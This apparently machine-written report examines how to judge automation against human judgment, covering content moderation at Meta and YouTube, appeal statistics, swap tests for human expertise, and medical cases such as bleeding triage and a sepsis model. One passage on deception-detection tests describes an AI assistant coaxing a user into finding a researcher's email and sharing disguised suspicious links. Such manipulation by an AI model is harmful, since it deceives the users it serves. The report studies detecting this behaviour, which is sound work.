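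A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Whether it is abusive depends on who is speaking and to whom, which a platform often doesn't know and may have good reasons not to record. Dialect can also change what a word means, so a reviewer who knows only the standard language, or a classifier trained only on it, may misjudge the word with high confidence.

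These problems need different remedies. A model that receives the whole thread, the caption and the account's history has most of the facts needed to recognise satire, quotation and journalism, so its remaining errors there would come mainly from failing to use that context. More of the thread may not help with a reclaimed slur if nothing in it shows who the speakers are, and it will not help with a dialect that the model handles poorly. In the experiments on news-site comments, one language model became less accurate about replies when it also received the previous comment.

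Context can also make innocent words abusive. The Oversight Board's paper describes anti-vaccine groups that call themselves "dinner parties" and users who write "unalive" to avoid words about death. People choose such codes because the software misses them, so a classifier's record on last year's codes is weak evidence of how well it will detect this year's.

### Cases in which automation missed the context

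In 2020, a user in Brazil posted an Instagram picture that showed the symptoms of breast cancer in eight photographs, five of them with visible nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes and the picture had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top. Meta then improved its software's ability to detect such signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed.

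Meta made the opposite error when it left up a Polish post that attacked transgender people and advocated suicide. The image showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, the text mentioned curtains that hang themselves and "spring cleaning", and the author's profile included an admission of transphobia. The picture alone was harmless, and the text made little sense without it. A reader had to combine the two, and ideally consider the profile as well, to recognise the attack.

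Some wrongful automated removals begin with a human mistake. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of the matching banks, and the software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case reached the Board. A reviewer who misjudges one post normally affects one user, but here the software repeated the mistake without anyone looking at what each user had written about the cartoon.

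After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza. In the Al-Shifa Hospital case, its software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near the hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, with no person involved in either decision. A lower threshold makes sense if missed violations have become more harmful, but in a war, removing footage also does more harm, because the public may need to see it. A single lower threshold applies equally to recruitment videos and witnesses' videos, even though removing a witness's video does more harm.

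Whether a sexual image made with AI is abusive depends largely on whether the person shown consented, which the image itself can't prove. Meta had added one such image, resembling an American public figure, to a matching bank because of news coverage. It added an image resembling an Indian public figure, which had received no such coverage, only after the Oversight Board asked about it. The Board proposed treating the use of AI in an intimate image as itself a sign that the person had not consented. That rule would make these cases depend less on context, so a classifier could handle more of them.

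The Board chooses cases that illustrate a problem, so its decisions can't be used to estimate error rates. Most of the software in these cases was also older and narrower than today's language models. The Board accepts that automation works for a large part of moderation but often fails in unusual and important situations. Its cases are most useful as a list of things to test.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

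In March 2020, YouTube began sending reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would not have broken any rules. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. The table combines removal totals from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) with appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and its percentages are calculated from these figures.

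| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The start of 2020 was already slightly unusual because the change began in March. Tubefilter (2020) reported that in the last quarter of 2019, YouTube removed 5.9 million videos, users appealed 1.9% of the removals, and 22% of those appeals succeeded.

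The extra removals were probably much less accurate than the usual ones. If 6.1 million of the removals in the second quarter led to as many appeals and reinstatements as in the first, the other 5.3 million led to 159,000 appeals, of which 120,000, or about 75%, succeeded. This is what one would expect if reviewers had previously prevented many such removals.

In September 2020, YouTube started to bring reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't measure the difference, because YouTube had both taken people out of many decisions and accepted lower accuracy on subjects such as violent extremism, where removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Human reviewers told to remove anything doubtful would also have removed more harmless videos. YouTube had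 also built the software mainly to find videos for people to check, and a classifier that works well for that purpose may flag far too much to make final decisions.

The episode is therefore good evidence that a human check was preventing mistakes in one system in 2020, but it can't show how a current language model would compare with the same reviewers.

### What appeal rates leave out

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all those removed in the second quarter. If YouTube's reviewers judged the appeals correctly, at least 1.4% of the removals were wrong. If removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, about 50% of all removals were wrong, or more than five million videos. The true share is probably between the two, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, but the records aren't enough to determine where.

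How many people appeal also depends on what they stand to gain. During the pandemic, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, which count against a channel, for videos it removed without human review, so the owners of those videos had less reason to appeal. An appeal process that is slow, confusing or available only in a foreign language would discourage people too. In the following invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages.

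| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Appeals about wrong removals | 100 (10% of them) | 30 (1%) |
| Appeals about correct removals | 180 (2% of them) | 70 (1%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 36% | 30% |
| Share of removals reversed | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The platform makes three times as many wrong removals in language B, yet both measures based on appeals make its moderation there look better. This happens only because users of language B rarely appeal, perhaps because they don't expect it to help.

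Missed violations almost never appear in these figures, because someone who posts a threat has no reason to appeal when it stays online. A person who reported the post can sometimes challenge the decision to leave it up, but a post that nobody reports leaves no record. A platform could therefore improve its appeal figures by removing less, even if its users then saw more abuse. To estimate both wrongful removals and missed violations, it would have to ask people who know the language to judge a random sample of posts, including ones it took no action on.

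### What European law requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how they use automation in moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. They must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. The largest platforms must report at least every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Platforms must not settle users' complaints about decisions by automated means alone.

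These reports can reveal problems that a worldwide average would hide, such as a much higher error rate in Greek than in English. But the Act doesn't specify who should supply the reference labels or which posts a platform should sample. One platform could have specialists recheck a random sample of removals, while another could count only the removals it reversed on appeal. The second method would give a low error rate wherever users seldom appeal, so comparing the two platforms' rates would mean little.

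The breakdown also covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic, Turkish or Amharic. The Oversight Board's paper uses Amharic as an example of a language in which a model trained mainly on machine-translated English might miss humour and cultural references. The Board advises companies not to rely on English tests or on averages that give English too much weight.

### The dispute over Meta's language models

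In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests. It would rely less on outside contractors, but people would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which could look harmless to a reviewer. AI systems can therefore use context better than reviewers when the decisive pattern is spread over several records.

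Meta says that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement in full. In 2025, Meta had claimed only that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

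On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published a very different account from several unnamed Meta employees, which Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarises. The employees said that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed harmless posts. They also said that moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff and that mistakes had become harder to fix. The Guardian added figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship. The group had documented 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.

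Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. Meta has not released the data behind its figures. The employees' examples may be unrepresentative, since staff tend to hear about removals that cause trouble. The rise in documented takedowns may partly reflect better monitoring, and nobody has shown how many were caused by AI. Meta attributes most of those in Brazil to court orders and electoral rules.

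Both accounts could still be accurate, because an average gives the most weight to the most common cases, just as the case mix decided the ranking in the worked example on routing. Suppose people and an AI system each judge the same 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them in languages the system handles badly.

| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the system handles well | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 7,200 (8%) |
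| Other languages | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| All posts | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 8,700 (8.7%) |

The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the second group. Someone who works on the second group would see moderation getting worse, while a manager looking at the total would see it improving. Such a group could be satire in English just as easily as posts in a particular language.

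Meta's figures suggest that results vary by type of content. If its tests include sexual solicitation, and mistakes there fell by over 60%, an overall fall of 13% means that mistakes fell by less than 13% in the other categories combined, and may have risen in some. This inference is uncertain because the two figures may come from different tests.

The number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. If people wrongly remove 10% of a million posts, they remove 100,000 harmless ones. If an automated system wrongly removes 8.7% of two million posts, it removes 174,000. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Users of languages that the older software did not cover may be seeing automated removals for the first time, both correct and mistaken.

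It also matters which reviewers Meta compared the systems with. Meta has long paid outside firms such as Accenture for manual review, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported, while its own employees have handled more complex cases. Meta also told the Guardian that it had introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. An AI system could easily make fewer mistakes than a hurried contractor with only a general knowledge of Arabic, but more than a reviewer who grew up with the dialect. If the specialists lose their jobs because the system beats the average reviewer, the posts they handled best may get worse decisions.

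The result also depends on who decided what counted as a mistake. According to The Decoder, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. A model can become more consistent than those reviewers, as formulas fitted to experts' past judgments were more consistent than the experts in the lens-model studies. But if most reviewers misread a certain dialect, the model will tend to misread it too. If the reference labels come from the same group of reviewers, the evaluator will count these shared mistakes as correct.

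The Oversight Board has cautiously welcomed the plan. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), its co-chairs list fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages among the possible benefits. They also warn that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and ask Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In October, the Board announced a study in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. It asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a post should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the models.

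### When reviewers disagree about the answer

In one of the Board's Russian cases, a supporter of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta removed the comment because its bullying rules covered negative claims about a person's character. The Board overturned the removal, finding that it may have been consistent with a strict reading of the rule but that Meta had ignored the wider context. Whether a reviewer was right to remove the comment therefore depends on whether the reference label comes from the text of the rule or from the Board's decision.

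Language models make the choice between such standards more urgent. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) identify a critical gap between platforms' rule-based policies and how AI enforces them. A model trained on past decisions learns what reviewers did, which may differ from both the written rule and its purpose.

Evaluators often settle disagreement among reviewers by majority vote, but this can give a classifier an advantage over a human reviewer even if it understands posts no better. Suppose that 60% of qualified reviewers think a certain kind of post breaks the rules and 40% think it doesn't. A panel of three randomly chosen reviewers will vote to remove such a post 64.8% of the time. Another randomly chosen reviewer will agree with the panel 53% of the time, while a classifier that always answers "remove" will agree with it 64.8% of the time.

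If such posts make up 10% of a test, and the reviewer and the classifier each get 4% of the remaining posts wrong, the reviewer's total error rate is 8.3% and the classifier's is 7.1%. The classifier then makes about 14% fewer mistakes, which is close to Meta's figure, and here the difference comes entirely from predicting the majority on disputed posts. There is no evidence that Meta's result arose this way, but its published figures don't rule it out.

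A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. With hundreds of reviewers, the panel would almost always vote to remove the disputed posts, so the classifier would score nearly 100% on them and a single reviewer about 60%. If the outvoted 40% are the people who speak the dialect or belong to the group that uses the slur, the larger panel only makes the wrong label more certain. Platforms still have reason to value consistency, even though it doesn't make a decision correct, because users can reasonably expect the same treatment for the same post.

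An evaluator can learn more by keeping each reviewer's answer and reporting error rates separately for posts on which reviewers agreed and posts on which they disagreed. Some reviewers should come from the community that the post concerns, because even unanimous reviewers can be wrong if none of them knows the decisive fact. For disputed posts, the evaluator can give all the reviewers the missing information, such as earlier messages or a native speaker's explanation of a phrase, and ask them again. If they now agree, they had lacked context, and a classifier that disagrees with them is probably wrong. If they remain divided, the platform has to decide what its rule means before anyone can count errors on those posts.

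## Tests on past decisions that detect human knowledge

Many organisations already record what their staff decided in each case and how the case turned out. Before a classifier is deployed, these records can reveal whether the staff had side information, even if the staff make more errors than the classifier. *Auditing for Human Expertise* tests for this by comparing pairs of cases whose recorded details are identical.

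### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Let X be the recorded features of a case, such as a patient's pulse and blood pressure, and let U be anything else a person can notice about it. Y is the outcome, and Ŷ is the person's decision, treated as a prediction of Y. Y and Ŷ may each depend on both X and U, and each also contains some noise. As an example of noise in decisions, Eren and Mocan (2018) found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team had unexpectedly lost.

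The test checks whether the data contradict a null hypothesis, which is that the person's decision Ŷ gives no information about the outcome Y beyond what X gives. This is written Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. The hypothesis holds if U is unrelated to the outcome, or if the person can't make use of U. Comparing the person's accuracy with a formula's can't settle whether it holds, because a person can use U and still do worse than a good formula.

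The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that have the same X.
2. Count the errors that the person made in all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the person's two decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the null hypothesis is true, luck determines which member of a pair got which decision, so swapping the decisions should not make results worse on average. If the shuffled decisions almost always do worse, the person must have been using information outside X to tell the two cases apart. The share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real decisions is, in effect, the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if the null hypothesis is true.

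Suppose two patients have the same recorded features, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. The admitted patient turns out to need urgent treatment, and the other recovers. Swapping the decisions would create two errors, a false negative and a false positive. If the doctor had made the opposite decisions, swapping them would remove two errors. When two patients have the same decision or the same outcome, swapping their decisions doesn't change the number of errors.

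With yes-or-no decisions, the test counts how many pairs the doctor got the right way round and how many the wrong way round. Each swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one false negative and one false positive, so the result does not depend on how bad one is compared with the other.

### Emergency patients with bleeding

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. An emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, published in 2000, which assigns 0 to 23 points based on nine facts: two blood test results, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask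 about.

A patient had a bad outcome if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome and compared the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity (bad outcomes admitted) | Specificity (other patients sent home) |
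|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule was far more accurate than the doctors, but few hospitals would want to use it. Among 1,000 such patients, it would send home about 113 who go on to have a bad outcome, compared with about four for the doctors. It would needlessly admit 93 patients, while the doctors would needlessly admit 441. The doctors' decisions therefore do less harm if a missed case is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless admission. Guidelines call for such rules to have a sensitivity of at least 99%, and the only rule in the table that achieves this needlessly admits slightly more people than the doctors did.

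The researchers then paired patients who matched on all nine facts and ran the test with 1,000 shuffles.

| Pairs | Pairs the doctors got the right way round | Pairs the doctors got the wrong way round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The first four rows use only identical pairs, but 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row match imperfectly. In the row with 500 pairs, a swap would have increased errors in 21 pairs and reduced them in 2. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, a swap would have been equally likely to increase or reduce errors in each of these 23 pairs. The chance of an increase in 21 or more of them would then be about 1 in 30,000.

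This is evidence of side information even though the score could be made more accurate than the doctors. The score, like any fixed formula based on the same nine values, gives the same result for both patients in an identical pair. When only one patient has a bad outcome, the formula must be right about exactly one of them. The doctors were right about both in 21 pairs and wrong about both in 2. Their low overall accuracy comes mostly from admitting 76% of the patients who would have been fine at home, which is a sign of caution and compatible with knowing a lot about the patients.

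The test detected a modest amount of side information. Shuffling the decisions within the 500 pairs would have added an average of 19 errors among those 1,000 patients, or 1.9 percentage points. The doctors admitted so many people that they rarely made different decisions for the two patients in a pair, which left few pairs that could reveal what they knew.

Tests on small samples can easily miss this kind of knowledge. With only 100 pairs, the p-value was above the usual limit of 0.05, so an evaluator with fewer records could have wrongly concluded that these doctors had nothing to add.

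### Other reasons the doctors might have done well

Some of what the doctors knew may have been in the hospital's computer. The score sorts blood pressure, pulse and the blood tests into bands, and the researchers paired patients by band. Two patients in the same band can have different blood pressures, and a doctor who sees the exact numbers may react to the difference. The exact numbers are side information relative to the score, but engineers could easily give them to a new model.

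Differences between the three hospitals could also produce this result. Suppose one hospital's patients are sicker than the nine facts suggest, and its doctors admit nearly everyone. Admission would then correlate with bad outcomes in the pooled data, even if no doctor could tell two patients at the same hospital apart. An evaluator can rule this out by pairing only patients from the same hospital or, better, patients who saw the same doctor.

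A more serious problem is that the test assumes decisions do not affect outcomes. An admitted patient might receive a procedure that a similar patient at home never gets, and the procedure counts as a bad outcome. The doctor's decision to admit would then look right because it led to the procedure. *Auditing for Human Expertise* points out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on these procedures, and that the data include returns to hospital. This reduces the problem, but the specialist can treat only admitted patients.

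Only a large effect of this kind could explain the result. At least 13 of the 21 pairs would have to be products of the admission itself for the remaining pairs (8 against 2) to be compatible with chance at the usual 5% level.

Missing data could also have favoured the doctors. The researchers could not tell which patients went home and later went to a hospital in another system, so these patients count as correctly sent home.

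### Cases that look alike to a whole class of models

Identical pairs become scarce once the input is at all detailed. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* divided 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups whose members had identical values on the nine facts. Most groups contained only a handful of people. The data were enough to suggest that doctors add information on average, but not to identify the patients for whom they add it. With X-rays or written notes, practically no two cases are identical.

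If an evaluator pairs cases that are similar but not identical, the person may have noticed the difference between them. The proof behind the test includes a penalty for this, which grows quickly. Suppose that, in each of 500 pairs, the odds of a doctor deciding one way round or the other are 50.1 to 49.9 when they should be even. The guaranteed limit on false alarms then rises from about 5% to about 44%, though the real rate could be much lower.

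Alur and colleagues therefore replaced identical cases with cases that a chosen class of models can't distinguish. They call a group of cases algorithmically indistinguishable if, within the group, the covariance between each model's output and the outcome lies between −α and α, where α is a small number. The models may predict a lot about the group as a whole, for example that 70% of its members are ill, but they can't predict which ones.

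If people's answers still correlate with the outcomes within such a group, the answers add something that no model in the class provides. An analyst can then use past cases to fit, for each group, a simple formula that turns the person's answer into a probability. Alur and colleagues prove that this formula beats every model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α in average squared error. Where people's answers are unrelated to the outcome, the formula gives them no weight.

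The evaluator has to choose the class of models, which can be a single score, a handful of commercial products, or an infinite family such as all decision trees with at most three questions. A larger class supports a stronger claim, but it requires more data and makes suitable groups harder to find.

### What the chest X-ray result proves

Alur and colleagues took 500 X-rays and grouped together those that got similar yes-or-no answers from eight image classifiers. One group consisted of the 148 patients whom all eight classifiers had labelled as having a collapsed lung.

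The radiologists beat the classifiers there on the Matthews correlation coefficient, but a classifier that answers yes every time always scores zero on that measure. Any radiologist even slightly better than random would have beaten it.

Accuracy is a harder test. If a share p of the group has the condition, answering yes every time is right with probability p. The first radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the patients with a collapsed lung and 42.9% of those without, and so was right with probability 0.840p + 0.429(1 − p). That is greater than p only if p is below about 73%. Here p was 71.6%, and the radiologist was right about one more patient than answering yes every time would have been.

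| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition recognised | 84.0% | 72.6% | 93.4% |
| Patients without the condition recognised | 42.9% | 47.6% | 19.0% |
| More accurate than always answering yes if p is below | 73% | 63% | 74% |
| Probability of a collapsed lung after the radiologist answers yes | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Probability of a collapsed lung after the radiologist answers no | 49% | 59% | 47% |

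The last two rows, calculated from the published rates, show how useful a second opinion is. If the first radiologist says no, the probability falls from 72% to 49%. That drop changes the decision only if a needless check is about as bad as a missed collapsed lung, or worse.

The radiologists' advantage also can't come from side information in the strict sense, because they saw only the X-ray. They may have read it better than the classifiers did. They may also have shared reading habits with the five other radiologists whose votes supplied the reference labels.

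Grouping by yes-or-no answers also discards information. Image classifiers normally compute a probability before answering, so 55% and 95% can both become a yes. The 148 patients may have the same answers but quite different probabilities. A fairer test would group patients by probability and check whether the radiologists could still tell them apart.

Results for other conditions were mixed. For fluid around the lungs and for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), at least two of the three radiologists beat the classifiers on the same measure for a sizeable minority of patients. The pattern looked similar for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs, but there were too few cases to be sure.

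### Turning the groups into a rule

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* reexamined the bleeding patients with a much larger class of models, all decision trees with up to three levels. It used 2,893 patients to build seven groups that these trees could not usefully subdivide, then tested the groups on the other 724. The doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcomes within these groups, most strongly in one of them.

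There was strong evidence that the doctors knew something the models didn't, but only weak evidence that combining the two improved predictions. Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a statistically significant change.

The groups also offer a simple way to divide the work. In each group, the hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the doctor decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. Two of them illustrate the range, with the percentages coming from the 724 test patients:

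| | Doctors decide for | Sensitivity | Needless admissions among patients without a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | Everyone | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Cautious rule | Everyone outside the highest-risk group | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Bold rule | One group of the seven | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The cautious rule automates 7.6% of decisions and changes none of them, because the doctors already admitted everyone in the highest-risk group. Its benefit is that it would prevent doctors from mistakenly sending home anyone in that group in future.

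The bold rule automates 86% of decisions. If 42% of patients have a bad outcome, it avoids about 136 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but misses about 10 more bad outcomes. It is the better rule only if missing one is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission, and its sensitivity is below the 99% in the guidelines.

The figures for the bold rule are probably also too favourable. The researchers highlighted it after seeing how the possible rules performed on the 724 test patients, and the rule that looks best among many usually does worse on new cases. The difference in sensitivity is about eight missed patients versus one. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 gave a sensitivity of 97% and needless admissions of 57% in the full data, which is almost as good and requires no doctor's judgment. A hospital considering the bold rule would have to compare it with this simpler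 one on new patients.

### Routing by the model's own confidence

Another way to choose which cases people decide is to send them those on which the model is least confident. To test whether this would have worked, an evaluator can sort past cases by the model's confidence and check whether people did better than the model on those with the lowest confidence.

This kind of test worked in a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. An AI system with web search judged the accuracy of each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict. Paid raters, who could also search the web, judged the same sentences without seeing the AI's verdicts.

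*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a different result. The test used paid non-expert raters and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. In both experiments, the human answer was the majority vote of several raters.

| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed tasks (Xu and colleagues) |
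|---|---|---|
| AI on all questions | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People on all questions | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI on its low-confidence questions | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same questions | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Routing by confidence, all questions | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In the fact-checking task, people were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Having people judge those sentences instead produced about 30 more correct verdicts, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

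They name two conditions that made this possible. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. In the mixed tasks, people's accuracy also fell less on the low-confidence questions, by about 15 points compared with the AI's 31. But the raters were 19 points less accurate than the AI overall, so they only roughly matched it on those questions.

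There was also less to gain on the mixed tasks. Xu and colleagues found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. By the same figures, the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%. A routing rule has to send people the first set of questions without sending them much of the second. The best rule gained 0.4 percentage points, or four questions out of 952. Three of the four required looking up facts on the web, the kind of task in which Jain and colleagues found their larger gain. The study had too few questions to distinguish a gain of this size from chance.

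Confidence was least useful in detecting deception, where the AI and the raters read conversations and judged whether an AI assistant was acting suspiciously. Xu and colleagues measured the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. It was about 0.81 on a set of questions from all the tasks, but about 0.50, which is chance, on the 306 deception cases. They tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and none did noticeably better.

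Yet people and the AI differed most usefully on deception. In one set of conversations, people caught an assistant coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links disguised as study materials. In another, people recognized familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI detected wrong amounts in routine payments. Sending suspected manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI might therefore work better than assigning cases by confidence. Xu and colleagues identified these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, so the rule would need testing on new conversations.

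A model's low confidence is therefore only a reason for an evaluator to look at a group of cases. Whether to send those cases to people depends on how well people did on them, and the answer may change as people gain practice. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations for low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, but that this stopped helping as the raters became more skilled.

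### What the records must contain

All these methods need a recorded human decision and a trustworthy outcome for each case. Air defence has very few such records, though the target-drone exercises Fogarty proposed after the Vincennes shootdown could supply some.

This kind of test is easier to run in content moderation, because platforms see many exact copies of the same text, which can be compared in pairs. If reviewers who can see the accounts usually remove a threat but not its recipient's repost of it, they are using information outside the text. The outcomes used to check their decisions would have to come from other reviewers who had seen the whole context, so the test could show only that the two groups agree because of information that isn't in the text.

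The test also requires an outcome that the decision can't change. X-ray diagnosis meets this condition because a radiologist's answer does not affect whether the lung has already collapsed. Bail decisions don't meet it because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, which is an example of the selective-labels problem.

The decisions don't have to predate the classifier. Patients who match on all nine facts also have the same Glasgow-Blatchford score, so it wouldn't matter if their doctors had seen the score before deciding. But if an evaluator pairs cases on only some of a classifier's inputs, and the person deciding has seen its output, knowledge that came from the classifier may appear to be the person's own.

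A positive result applies only to the inputs that the evaluator tested. A language model that reads the nurse's notes might find that a patient takes blood thinners, and one that listens to the consultation might pick up much of what the doctor learned by asking. Neither existed in a usable form when these patients came to hospital, so we can't tell from the 21 pairs against 2 whether doctors would add anything to such a model.

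To test whether doctors' decisions add anything to a new model's predictions, an evaluator could run the model on old records, pair patients to whom it gives the same probability, and swap the doctors' decisions within each pair. *Auditing for Human Expertise* did this with the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Among 500 pairs with equal scores, swapping made the decisions less accurate in 21 and more accurate in 3. Pairs matched on a model's output are easy to find, but the result is harder to interpret because two patients can have the same score for different reasons. Doctors may do well simply by weighing the recorded facts better than the score does.

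## Trials before deployment

The swap test uses old records to show whether people knew something that a classifier's inputs leave out. Before automating, an organisation also has to test the classifier itself. Developers usually hold back a random sample of past cases, called a random test set, and report how many the classifier gets right.

A classifier's high score on a test set can hide a human advantage on cases that depend on context. If a person and a classifier both answer 1,000 cases, and 20 of those depend on context, those 20 can account for at most 2 percentage points of the difference in their overall accuracy.

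| | Cases | Person's mistakes | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 98 (10%) | 49 (5%) |
| Context-dependent | 20 | 4 (20%) | 10 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 102 (10.2%) | 59 (5.9%) |

The classifier makes fewer mistakes than the person overall, but it does no better than a coin toss on 20 of the cases. It makes 49 fewer mistakes on ordinary cases and 6 more on context-dependent ones. The person does less harm overall if a mistake on a context-dependent case is more than about eight times as bad as one on an ordinary case, or if the classifier will be used where context-dependent cases are common enough for the person to make fewer mistakes.

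A random test set can also mislead when the classifier's inputs already contain people's judgment.

### A sepsis model that relied on clinicians' suspicions

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, released a model that keeps recalculating each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

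Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics. The dispute with Epic was partly about the reference label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise.

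Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They varied when they stopped counting the model's predictions. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
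|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then, or until the first such order if it came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, sepsis was about as common among flagged patients as among all patients, so an alert was uninformative.
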